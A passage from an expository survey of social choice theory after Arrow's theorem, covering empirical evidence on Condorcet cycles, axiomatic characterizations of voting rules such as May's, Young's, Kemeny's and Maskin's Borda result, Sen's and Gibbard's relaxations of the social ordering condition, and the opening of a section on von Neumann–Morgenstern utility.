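Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that this reply cannot save one of the principles Riker attacked, even if cycles never occur. The principle is that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. Ingham imagines a flawless election, with honest candidates, well-informed voters and an accurate count, in which the preferences of three equal camps form Condorcet's cycle. Whoever wins, a majority prefers somebody else. The principle therefore implies that no winner could be legitimate, which seems absurd for a flawless election. The objection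 holds even if the case is improbable, because the principle is about what legitimacy requires, and philosophers routinely test such claims on improbable cases.

A populist who defines the popular will by a supermajority can still face cycles. Suppose the people prefer x to y only when at least three quarters of them do. If four equal groups of voters rank the options A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C, then three quarters prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. In general, a threshold of q out of n voters, short of unanimity, allows cycles once there are at least n/(n − q) options.

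The Borda count escapes this argument, as Ingham acknowledges, because it always puts some option at the top. He objects that it violates independence. In his view, a statement that the people prefer x to y should report their attitudes to x and y, so it should not become false because they change their minds about z. This is a better argument for independence than Arrow's example of a candidate who dies, but it applies to the meaning of "the popular will", not to voting rules in general. A more modest populist can also avoid the argument by holding that a Condorcet winner should win whenever one exists, and saying nothing about legitimacy when there is none. The frequency of cycles matters a great deal to her and to anyone worried about unstable decisions, as Ingham accepts in the case of instability.

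### Can discussion create a shared line?

Riker himself suggested that discussion might lead voters to see the options along a common political dimension, though he expected this only on minor issues. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from nine Deliberative Polls. In each, organisers interviewed a random sample of the public, sent them balanced briefing material and brought them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts. They then asked participants the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues on which people ranked three or more options.

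The measure was the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on one common line. On average it rose by 0.101, but the change depended on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

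The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options on that issue have a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

Agreement on the best option fell on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so the share did not rise simply because participants came to agree. Learning seems to have mattered, since the share rose by 0.147 among participants who did better on factual questions at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. In New Haven, half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed the airport first. In both groups, most or all of the rise on revenue sharing came in the period when they discussed it, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the rise.

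Nine of the thirteen issues concern electricity in Texas, so the evidence is narrower than the number of issues suggests. Of the other four, only revenue sharing shows a clear rise. Discussion did not remove any cycles, because every issue already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend, even where fewer than a quarter of participants had rankings that fit the same line. Discussion did change which option won on eight issues.

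### How often majorities cycle

The absence of cycles in those polls fits the evidence from elections. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Over 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The researchers turned these ratings into rankings, placed unrated parties last and compared every pair.

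They found no cycle that left a parliamentary election without a Condorcet winner, and only one that did so in a presidential election, in Peru in 2011. To check for sampling error, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of these samples produced such a cycle. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Earlier researchers had found likely cycles in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. The new study could not test the American case, because the American survey asked about only two candidates.

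Actual ballots also usually produce a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) covers 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and all but two had one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 elections, most of which filled several seats, and reports that 13 had no Condorcet winner.

Condorcet winners were less common in datasets from outside politics. Of 22,309 online polls in *BallotRank*, only 73.62% had one, though many polls are small and ties may explain part of the gap. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes rankings of cities, and only 37% of those datasets had an option that strictly beat every other. Another 28% had an option that beat or tied with every other. There is no obvious way to line up cities as voters may be able to line up parties, roughly from left to right.

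Mackie's factual claim therefore looks sound for national elections between parties or candidates. These counts don't test McKelvey's case, in which someone can propose any combination of policies. They also give weaker assurance than Black's theorem, which rules out cycles if every voter's preferences fit the line. Large electorates almost always include some people whose preferences don't fit, so majority rule needs a backup for the occasional cycle.

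*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes such a case in Oakland, California. The city used ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Hutchinson won, although more voters preferred Manigo to Hutchinson than the reverse. But Manigo was not a Condorcet winner either, so electing Manigo instead would not have satisfied Condorcet's principle.

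## Axioms that single out one voting rule, from 1952

Majority rule needs a backup for cycles, and many rules could serve. From 1952, theorists chose among them using Arrow's method of listing conditions, or axioms, and checking which rules satisfy them all. Arrow had shown that no rule satisfies all of his axioms. A *characterization* is a list of axioms that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies.

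Characterization and impossibility theorems are closely related. If only one rule meets a list of axioms, and that rule breaks another axiom, then adding that axiom to the list turns the characterization into an impossibility theorem, because no rule meets the longer list. Removing an axiom from an impossible list can do the reverse. For example, Arrow's other axioms allow only rules with a dictator once non-dictatorship is dropped.

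### Two options

The mathematician Kenneth May published the first well-known characterization in 1952. There are two options, x and y. Each voter prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and the result is x, y or a tie. May used three axioms:

- *Anonymity*: if voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches x and y on her ballot, the result switches too.
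- *Positive responsiveness*: if the result is x or a tie, and one voter then changes her ballot in x's favour, the result is x. The same holds for y.

Only majority rule meets all three. Anonymity means the result depends only on how many voters prefer each option. Suppose equal numbers prefer x and y. If every voter swaps x and y, the numbers stay the same, so the result does too. But neutrality requires the swap to reverse the result, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. Now suppose x has k more supporters than y. If k of x's supporters were indifferent instead, there would be a tie. If they then return to x one at a time, positive responsiveness ensures that the first breaks the tie in favour of x and the others keep x ahead.

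Each axiom rules out some familiar voting rules. A chair's casting vote violates anonymity. A two-thirds requirement for changing a constitution violates neutrality because it favours the status quo. A rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees violates positive responsiveness.

May's theorem also gives a short proof of a weaker version of Arrow's. With three options, independence makes each pair a separate two-option vote. If the rule must also meet May's axioms on every pair, it has to be pairwise majority voting, which produces a cycle with Condorcet's three voters. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it replaces May's axioms with much milder ones.

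### Merging two groups

H. Peyton Young extended this approach to three or more options in 1974 and 1975. His central axiom, which he called consistency and Moulin later called *reinforcement*, applies when two separate groups of voters use the same rule and have at least one winner in common. The winners of the merged group must then be exactly the ones the two groups share. It would be odd if two districts each elected A but together elected B.

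A *scoring rule* gives a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking, and the option with the most points wins. Examples are the Borda count and plurality voting, which gives points only for first place. All scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, since an option that leads in both groups still leads when we add its points. Young proved the much harder converse, that any rule satisfying reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality and continuity is a scoring rule. Continuity here means that if one group elects x alone, enough copies of that group will outvote any other group of fixed size. Without continuity, a rule may also use a second set of points to break ties left by the first.

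Two more axioms single out Borda. *Faithfulness* requires that a lone voter's favourite wins. *Cancellation* requires a tie among all the options if every pairwise majority vote is a tie. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. Each pair is tied, so all three options must tie. If the three positions are worth 1, s and 0, then A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s, so s must be one half. Young thus justifies equal steps between positions by the idea that opposite rankings cancel out, instead of by Borda's own defence. A supporter of plurality voting would reject that idea, because B is nobody's favourite.

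The same approach works for other kinds of ballot. Myerson, in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, derived scoring rules from reinforcement, neutrality and an axiom about overwhelming majorities, without assuming that voters submit rankings. One such rule is *approval voting*, in which each voter approves as many options as she likes and the option with the most approvals wins. Peter Fishburn characterized it in 1978, and in 2006 Carlos Alós-Ferrer showed that three axioms are enough: reinforcement, faithfulness (a lone voter's approved options win) and cancellation (if all options have equally many approvals, they all tie).

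The proof starts with two groups of voters, P and Q, that give each option the same number of approvals. It then adds a third group, R, whose approvals bring every option up to the same total when combined with either P or Q. Q and R together produce a tie among all options, so adding them to P leaves P's winners unchanged. Likewise, adding P and R to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both additions produce the same merged group, so P and Q must have the same winners, which means the winners depend only on the approval totals.

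We can therefore replace any group with one that has the same totals but simpler ballots. Some voters in the new group approve only the highest-scoring options, some approve those and the next highest, and so on. Each of these voters, if she were the only one, would elect all the options she approves. The highest-scoring options are the only ones on every ballot, so by reinforcement they win.

### Condorcet winners against reinforcement

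Condorcet's 81-voter example showed that scoring rules sometimes reject a Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977) uses an argument suggested by Bengt Hansson to prove that, with at least three options, no rule of any kind both satisfies reinforcement and always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

Nine voters are enough to start an example:

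| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1, so there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a rule elects A from these nine voters. Consider two committees with this profile and a third with 11 members, six of whom rank A, C, B and five of whom rank C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner in the third committee, so all three elect A. By reinforcement, A must also win if the three committees merge. But among the 29 members, C beats both A and B by 15 to 14, so C is the Condorcet winner. A rule that elects B or C from the nine voters runs into the same problem, because each also loses to another option.

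Reinforcement and Condorcet's principle conflict only when there is a cycle. Young and Levenglick point out that electing Condorcet winners is consistent with reinforcement as long as one exists in each group and in the merged group. Cycles are nearly absent from national elections, which weakens reinforcement as a practical argument against Condorcet's principle. Choosing by lottery can also reconcile the two, and a version of reinforcement helps to characterize one such rule, maximal lotteries.

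### Kemeny's rule

John Kemeny proposed a rule in 1959 that avoids part of this conflict by choosing a whole ranking. For each possible group ranking, we count how often it agrees with a voter about a pair of options. The ranking with the most agreements wins. For the nine voters above, the counts are:

| Group ranking | Agreements on A and B | On B and C | On A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
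| A, B, C | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Kemeny's rule ranks A first, B second and C third. It overrides the weakest majority, C over A, as Condorcet recommended. The Borda count gives A and B 10 points each and C 7, so A and B tie.

Young and Levenglick showed that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies both a form of reinforcement and a form of Condorcet's principle. Their reinforcement axiom applies to whole rankings: if two groups have some winning ranking in common, the merged group's winning rankings are exactly the shared ones. Kemeny's rule meets it because a ranking's agreements with voters add up across groups. Under their Condorcet axiom, if a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking may put y immediately above x. Kemeny's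 rule meets this too, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking affects only the agreements about that pair, so if a majority disagreed with their order, the swap would give a ranking with more agreements.

However, Kemeny's rule can violate reinforcement for winners. In the example with three committees, it gives A, B, C in two of them and A, C, B in the third, but C, A, B when their votes are combined. Young and Levenglick's axiom doesn't apply because the committees agree on the winner but not on the full ranking. Someone who only needs to fill one post may care little whether the full rankings agree.

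Young gave the rule a different defence in 1988, based on Condorcet's view of voting as evidence. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p above one half, independently of everything else. If a ranking has a agreements and d disagreements with the votes, the probability of those votes if it is correct is proportional to

$$p^{a}(1-p)^{d}.$$

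Since a + d is the same for every ranking, the ranking with the most agreements makes the votes most likely. This argument supports Kemeny's rule only where there is a correct answer to find. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since a voter with a consistent ranking can't judge three pairs independently.

### Regretting a vote

Hervé Moulin found another conflict in 1988. Some rules always elect a single winner and choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When there are at least four options, every such rule sometimes gives an honest voter a winner she likes less than the one she would have got by staying at home.

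Scoring rules don't have this problem. If x would win without her, then every option she ranks below x gains at most as many points from her ballot as x does, so none of them can overtake x. (This assumes that the rule breaks ties in a fixed order.)

To prove Moulin's theorem, suppose that a rule elects Condorcet winners and never causes such regret. If y beats x by a larger margin than any margin by which y loses, then the rule can't elect x. Suppose it did. We could then add voters who rank x first and y second, one at a time, until their number was one more than y's largest losing margin. Each time, x would have to keep winning, or the new voter would regret voting. But y would now beat every option other than x. It would also still beat x, because margins are either all odd or all even when nobody's ranking has ties, so y's original lead over x was greater than the number of new voters.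 That would make y the Condorcet winner, which contradicts x winning.

An election has 15 voters. Three rank the candidates A, D, B, C; three rank them A, D, C, B; four rank them B, C, A, D; and five rank them D, B, C, A. Then four more voters arrive, all ranking them C, A, B, D.

| Pair | Margin with 15 voters | Margin with 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B by 3 | A by 1 |
| A and C | C by 3 | C by 7 |
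| A and D | A by 5 | A by 9 |
| B and C | B by 9 | B by 5 |
| B and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |
| C and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |

With 15 voters, A beats D by 5 and never loses by more than 3, so D can't win. D beats both B and C by 7 and never loses by more than 5, so neither of them can win, and A is elected. With 19 voters, C beats A by 7 and never loses by more than 5, so A can't win. B beats C by 5 and never loses by more than 3, so C can't win. A beats D by 9 and never loses by more than 7, so D can't win, and B is elected. The four late voters all prefer A to B, so at least one of them would have done better by not voting.

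Moulin also showed that with three options, some rules that elect Condorcet winners avoid the problem. And a voter can't regret voting if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after she arrives, because her ballot can change the winner from x to y only if she prefers y to x. As with reinforcement, the problem arises only when there are cycles or ties.

### Maskin's weaker independence condition

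The economist Eric Maskin has used a characterization to answer Arrow. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) argues that independence has one good purpose, to stop candidates from splitting the vote. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting, though 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win.

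Maskin thinks a weaker condition, *modified independence*, is enough to prevent this. It requires the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each voter ranks them in the same order, with the same number of other options between them, in both. No voter in Maskin's example ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the change, so the group must rank Kasich and Trump the same way in both cases, which plurality voting does not do.

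Counting the options a voter ranks between two others gives a rule rough evidence about how strongly she prefers one to the other. Suppose an observer knows nothing about x, y and z, so every assignment of the voter's three utility levels to them is equally likely. If the voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y runs from her highest level to her lowest. If she ranks z above or below both, the gap covers only part of that range. The expected gap is therefore larger when z lies between them. Maskin shows that the observer can infer nothing else about the gap without more information.

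His theorem concerns rules that produce a social ranking for a continuous population, where only the share of voters with each ranking matters. The axioms are unrestricted domain (for rankings without ties), modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, ranking consistency and continuity. Positive responsiveness extends May's axiom to each pair of options. Ranking consistency is a weak form of reinforcement. If separate groups all have the same social ranking, without ties, the top option in that ranking must also come top when the groups merge. Continuity means that the profiles in which the group ranks x at least as high as y form a closed set, so small changes in the shares can't reverse a strict ranking without passing through a tie.

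Only the Borda count meets all seven. If we drop any one of them, other rules become possible:

| Axiom dropped | Another rule that meets the rest |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority voting, where there are no cycles |
| Modified independence | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Borda with extra weight for some voters |
| Neutrality | Borda with extra points for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | A tie among all options, whatever voters want |
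| Ranking consistency | A more complicated formula for three options, devised by Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | Borda, except at certain tied profiles |

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see when voters use only the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If each has a third of the voters, anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie, since any other result would treat the options differently. The first and third rankings both put A immediately above B, so by modified independence, moving voters between them can't affect how the group ranks A and B. A and B therefore tie whenever exactly a third of voters rank B, C, A. By positive responsiveness, A beats B when fewer than a third do and loses to B when more do. The Borda count gives the same result, because each B, C, A ballot gives B a lead of two points over A and every other ballot gives A a lead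 of one. In the nine-voter profile, exactly three voters rank B, C, A, which is why A and B tie.

Later work has shown how much modified independence contributes to singling out Borda. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that differ from Borda but satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and a weaker form of positive responsiveness. For four or more options and a finite number of voters, a companion paper, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), proves that the only rules satisfying unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity and neutrality are Borda, Borda in reverse and a permanent tie. Pareto then excludes the last two. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend Maskin's result to finitely many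 voters by adding an axiom that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much.

### The dispute over the axioms

Critics of Borda can respond to Maskin with the five-voter profile in which three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins the Borda count there only because C is running. Maskin doesn't count C as a spoiler, because he defines a spoiler as a candidate who takes first-place rankings, and nobody ranks C first. But every voter ranks C directly below B, so B's party could win by nominating C as a slightly worse copy of B.

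This also weakens the argument about strength of preference. Maskin assumes that the observer can't tell the options apart, which is reasonable if a society adopts its voting rule long before it knows the candidates. But parties choose their candidates after they know the rule. If B's party nominates C because C resembles B, then C's position between B and A is weak evidence of how strongly anyone prefers B to A.

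A characterization can't settle such a dispute, because anyone who dislikes the rule can reject an axiom. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) acknowledges that its own central axiom "may be viewed as quite strong". The number of characterizations is also little reason to prefer a rule. Chebotarev and Shamis had listed more than forty for scoring rules by 1998, according to *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules*, and several of those rules can give different results from the same votes.

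A characterization can narrow the disagreement. With four or more options, someone who accepts unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality and Pareto but rejects Borda must also reject modified independence. She then has to explain why the options a voter ranks between x and y should not count in the way Maskin proposes, or why something else should count too.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020) offer one such alternative in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*. They also weaken Arrow's independence, but allow opinions about other options to cancel x's defeat of y only when those opinions add to the conflict among majorities. Together with five widely accepted axioms, this weaker condition singles out a method that discards only the weakest majority in each cycle. The five-voter profile has no cycle, so a committee that accepts these axioms must elect A, while one that accepts Maskin's must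 elect B.

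## Asking for less than a full social ordering, from 1954

Maskin, Holliday and Pacuit weaken independence. An older line of work keeps independence and weakens the social ordering condition, which requires the group's ranking to be complete and transitive.

Arrow had justified that condition by saying that a group's choices should "reflect rational choice-making". The economist Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected that Arrow had taken a property of individual choice and applied it to groups. We can call a person irrational if her preferences run in a circle, but a group has only its members' preferences, so we have no reason to expect the results of its votes to fit together as if one mind had chosen them. Buchanan wrote that voting and markets rest on a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility". DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*,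 cites this line to support the view that democracy exists to give each individual a say, not to discover a will of the people.

Buchanan even saw some merit in cycles. If every option loses to some other option, no majority can entrench its choice, and people who lose one vote may win a later one. But the councillors who moved from (10, 10) to (67, 67) by a series of votes could also overturn earlier choices, and they all ended up worse off.

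Arrow answered in the 1963 edition of his book, where he no longer relied on the comparison with a rational person. He argued instead, without developing the idea further, that a transitive ordering matters because it makes the group's final choice independent of the path it takes to get there.

### Path independence

Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, made it precise. Suppose a committee has too many options to consider at once. It divides them into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses again among the survivors. Its choices are *path independent* if the way it divides the options never affects the final result. Let C(S) be the options in S that no other option in S beats. Then for any two sets S and T,

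$$C(S \cup T) = C\big(C(S) \cup C(T)\big).$$

Pairwise majority voting fails this test with Condorcet's three voters, for whom A beats B, B beats C and C beats A:

| First round | Survivor | Second round | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Whoever arranges the rounds can pick any winner. If the committee considers all three at once, it has no unbeaten option to choose.

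A full ordering rules this out, but it is enough for the group's strict preference to be transitive, even if its ties are not. Economists call such preferences *quasi-transitive*. They are common in individuals, too. Someone may be unable to taste the difference that one more grain of sugar makes to her coffee, yet still prefer one lump to none.

To see why this is enough, suppose that there are finitely many options and that strict preference is transitive. An option that nothing beats survives both rounds. Now suppose that an option y beats x. If y reaches the second round, it eliminates x there, unless x is already out. If y is eliminated in the first round, then y is beaten by some option that nothing else in its set beats. That option reaches the second round and, by transitivity, also beats x, so x is still eliminated. The survivors are therefore the options that nothing beats, however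 the committee divided the full set.

Path independence also requires transitive strict preference. Suppose the group would choose x alone from x and y, and y alone from y and z. If it starts with y and z, it picks y, then picks x over y, so its final choice from all three is x alone. If it starts with x and y instead, it picks x, and its choice between x and z must then also be x alone, so it strictly prefers x to z. Arrow's reply to Buchanan is therefore a good argument for transitive strict preference, but it doesn't support the rest of the social ordering condition.

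### Sen's rule

Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement and all of Arrow's other conditions. His rule ranks x above y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. If some people prefer x and others prefer y, or if everyone is indifferent, the two options tie.

The rule works for every profile, and it ranks x above y when everyone prefers x. It satisfies independence because it uses only people's preferences between x and y to rank them. With two or more people there is no dictator, because anyone can block anyone else. Its strict preference is transitive. If nobody prefers y to x or z to y, then nobody prefers z to x, and anyone who prefers x to y also prefers x to z.

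The two voters from the earlier example rank three options C, A, B and B, C, A. Both prefer C to A, so the group does too. They disagree about the other two pairs, so B ties with both A and C. These ties are not transitive, but the group can still choose B or C, and it ends up with those two whichever options it compares first. Arrow's 1950 argument that a rule cannot declare a tie whenever two people disagree assumed transitive ties, so it does not apply here.

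But the rule settles very little. If 999,999 people want a reform and one prefers the status quo, the rule declares a tie. If selfish people divide a cake, every division that uses up the whole cake ties with every other, including one that gives it all to one person. In the five-voter profile on which Borda's and Condorcet's followers disagree, the rule rejects C, which everyone ranks below B, and leaves A and B tied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen himself noted that people would not generally find the rule attractive.

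No rule of this kind that treats people equally is more decisive, either. Sen proved in 1970 that his rule is the only one with quasi-transitive results that satisfies unrestricted domain, independence, anonymity and a stronger Pareto condition, which requires x to be ranked above y whenever someone prefers x and nobody prefers y.

### Gibbard's oligarchies

Allan Gibbard worked out what happens without anonymity. Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard’s Harvard Seminar Paper*, traces the work to a graduate seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls ran at Harvard in 1968–69. The philosopher Frederic Schick had proposed to escape Arrow's theorem by allowing intransitive ties. Gibbard replied in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), published 45 years after the seminar, that this leads to a dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's".

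Suppose there are at least three options and finitely many people, and a rule with quasi-transitive results satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto and independence. Then there is exactly one group of people, the *oligarchs*, with two powers:

- If all the oligarchs prefer x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- If any one oligarch prefers x to y, the rule does not rank y above x.

Gibbard called this a *liberum veto oligarchy*, after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, while Sen's rule makes everyone an oligarch.

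The proof reuses the first step of Arrow's, which shows that a group that gets its way on one pair is decisive on every pair. Piggins (2017) points out in *Sen’s proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that this step needs only transitive strict preference. Arrow's proof uses full transitivity later, to shrink a decisive group to one person.

Take any two decisive groups, G and H, and this profile:

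| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | x, y, z |
| In G only | z, x, y |
| In H only | y, z, x |
| In neither | z, y, x |

Everyone in G prefers x to y, and everyone in H prefers y to z. The rule must therefore rank x above y and y above z, and so x above z. Only the people in both groups prefer x to z, so by step one they are decisive on every pair. The overlap cannot be empty, since the rule would then rank x above z when everyone prefers z to x. With finitely many people, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach a decisive group that lies inside every other decisive group, and its members are the oligarchs.

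To show that each oligarch has a veto, suppose that oligarch i prefers x to y, but the rule ranks y above x. Now suppose that everyone's preferences between x and y stay the same, everyone ranks a third option z below x, and i prefers z to y while everyone else prefers y to z. The rule still ranks y above x, and it ranks x above z by Pareto, so it ranks y above z. Since only i prefers z to y, this makes "everyone except i" a decisive group, which contradicts the fact that every decisive group includes all the oligarchs.

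This explains why intransitive ties help so little. With them, the proof no longer leads to a single dictator, but power over one pair still spreads to every pair. A society can only choose the size of its oligarchy. Most people have no say when a small oligarchy agrees, and a large one will seldom agree on anything controversial. Giving up completeness while keeping transitivity also produces an oligarchy, and when the oligarchs disagree about two options, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

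### Banning only cycles

We can weaken the condition further and ask only that strict preference never runs in a circle, a property called *acyclicity*. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) explains that acyclicity is both necessary and sufficient for a preference relation to pick out at least one best option from every finite set.

Path independence no longer holds. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, while x and z tie. When the group considers all three together, only x is unbeaten. But if the group first compares x with y, y is eliminated before it is compared with z, and x and z tie in the second round.

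In return, power stops spreading from pair to pair, because x above y and y above z no longer imply x above z. This allows some reasonable rules. Suppose 100 people rank three options, and the group ranks x above y only if at least 67 prefer x. A cycle would need at least 67 votes for each of three preferences, or 201 in all. A voter with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three, so 100 voters can supply at most 200 votes. This rule satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto and independence, treats all voters alike and gives nobody a veto.

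The advantage shrinks as the number of options grows. Excluding cycles requires a threshold of 91 votes out of 100 with ten options, and unanimity with 100 options. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb generalised this in 1977. They showed that somebody has a veto if there are at least as many options as people and an acyclic rule satisfies independence and Pareto, treats all options alike, and never counts extra support for an option against it.

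The four rankings that produced a cycle of three-quarters majorities show why. If four people each hold a different one of these rankings, each step of the cycle has three supporters. If nobody had a veto, any three people could overrule the fourth, and the group's preferences would form that cycle.

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein had already shown in 1972 that even with few options, someone must have a veto or be a dictator if the rule has to be sensitive to votes. They added positive responsiveness, May's requirement that one voter's change of mind breaks a tie. With at least three people, a quasi-transitive rule must then have a dictator, not just Gibbard's oligarchy. If two oligarchs disagree about x and y, their vetoes keep the options tied even when a third person changes her mind, which violates the requirement. There can therefore be only one oligarch. With at least four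 people, an acyclic rule must still give somebody a veto.

The 67-vote rule avoids their result because it violates positive responsiveness. It declares a tie when 50 people prefer x and 50 prefer y, and it still declares a tie if 16 of y's supporters switch to x. These wide ties prevent the cycles. A society might accept them when voting on a constitutional amendment, because it can keep the old text, but a tie doesn't help much when voters must fill a post.

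### Without Pareto, or without a last person

In 1972, Robert Wilson kept the full ordering but dropped Pareto. He required only that, for every x and y, the group ranks x at least as high as y in some profile, so that no strict ranking is fixed in advance. When there are at least three options, a rule that also satisfies unrestricted domain and independence must tie all the options in every profile, have a dictator, or have an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences the group always reverses. Gendler's theorem about Borda has the same pattern, with Borda, reversed Borda and a permanent tie as the three possibilities.

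Arrow's Pareto condition thus excludes less than it seems to. It rules out only the permanent tie and the inverse dictator, which hardly anyone would want. *Quasitransitive Social Choice Without the Pareto Principle* drops the condition, as Wilson did, and requires only quasitransitivity, as Sen did. It separates out the options that nothing can beat and repeats the analysis among them until none are left or the set stops shrinking.

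The other retreat is to allow infinitely many people. Arrow's proof needs a finite population, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that all of Arrow's conditions can hold together in an infinite one.

Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann described the resulting rules in 1972. Under Arrow's conditions, the decisive groups form an *ultrafilter*. Any group that contains a decisive group is decisive, the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive, and whenever we divide the population in two, exactly one part is decisive. In a finite population, these properties imply that one person is decisive alone. In an infinite population, there may be no decisive individual or finite group.

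This is less democratic than it sounds. If we represent the population as a continuous line, as economists often do for large markets, and cut it into 1,000 equal parts, exactly one part is decisive, so a tenth of one percent of the people can overrule everyone else. If we cut the line into a million parts, the decisive group is a thousand times smaller. Kirman and Sondermann wrote of "invisible dictators", because these shrinking groups converge on a dictator who is not a member of the population. Nobody could use such a rule in practice either, because the proof that it exists relies on the axiom of choice, or a weaker form of it, and gives no way to work out which groups are decisive.

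### Independence and fixity

Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility mainly to two requirements. One is independence, here meaning that opinions about unavailable options make no difference to the choice. The other, which he calls *fixity*, is that every choice is determined by a single social preference relation that does not depend on which options are available. Sen's rule, Gibbard's oligarchies and the 67-vote rule all still satisfy both.

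Arrow's case for independence gives little support to fixity. Hansson's reply to the observability argument implies that a group with C available might reasonably use people's opinions of C to choose between A and B. Fixity forbids this, because the group's ranking of A and B would then depend on whether C was available.

A group that gives up fixity can run a new Borda count on each set of available options. In the five-voter profile, the group chooses B when C is available and A when C is not. Each choice depends only on opinions about the available options, every profile yields a result, and no voter is a dictator. An option never wins if everyone prefers another available option to it.

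The drawback is the path dependence that Arrow warned about. If the committee first compares B with C, B survives and then loses to A. If it considers all three together, B wins. The chair can therefore decide between A and B by choosing whether to hold a preliminary round.

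## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem, from 1955

Buchanan, Sen and Gibbard questioned what kind of result a rule should give, but they kept rankings as its only input. In the five-voter profile, where three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the rankings don't show how much the three A-voters would mind getting B. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had described a way to find out, by asking people which risks they would take.

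### Measuring utility with lotteries

Suppose one of the A-voters must choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0. At some value of p in between she is indifferent, and that value is her *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility* for B, on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0. A utility of 0.9 means she finds B nearly as good as A, and 0.1 means she finds it little better than C.

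The method works if her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two more axioms:

- *Continuity*: if she prefers x to y and y to z, then some lottery between x and z is better than y, and another is worse.
- *Substitution*: if she prefers x to y, she also prefers any chance of x to the same chance of y when both lotteries otherwise give z. (Economists usually call this axiom independence, but it is unrelated to Arrow's condition.)

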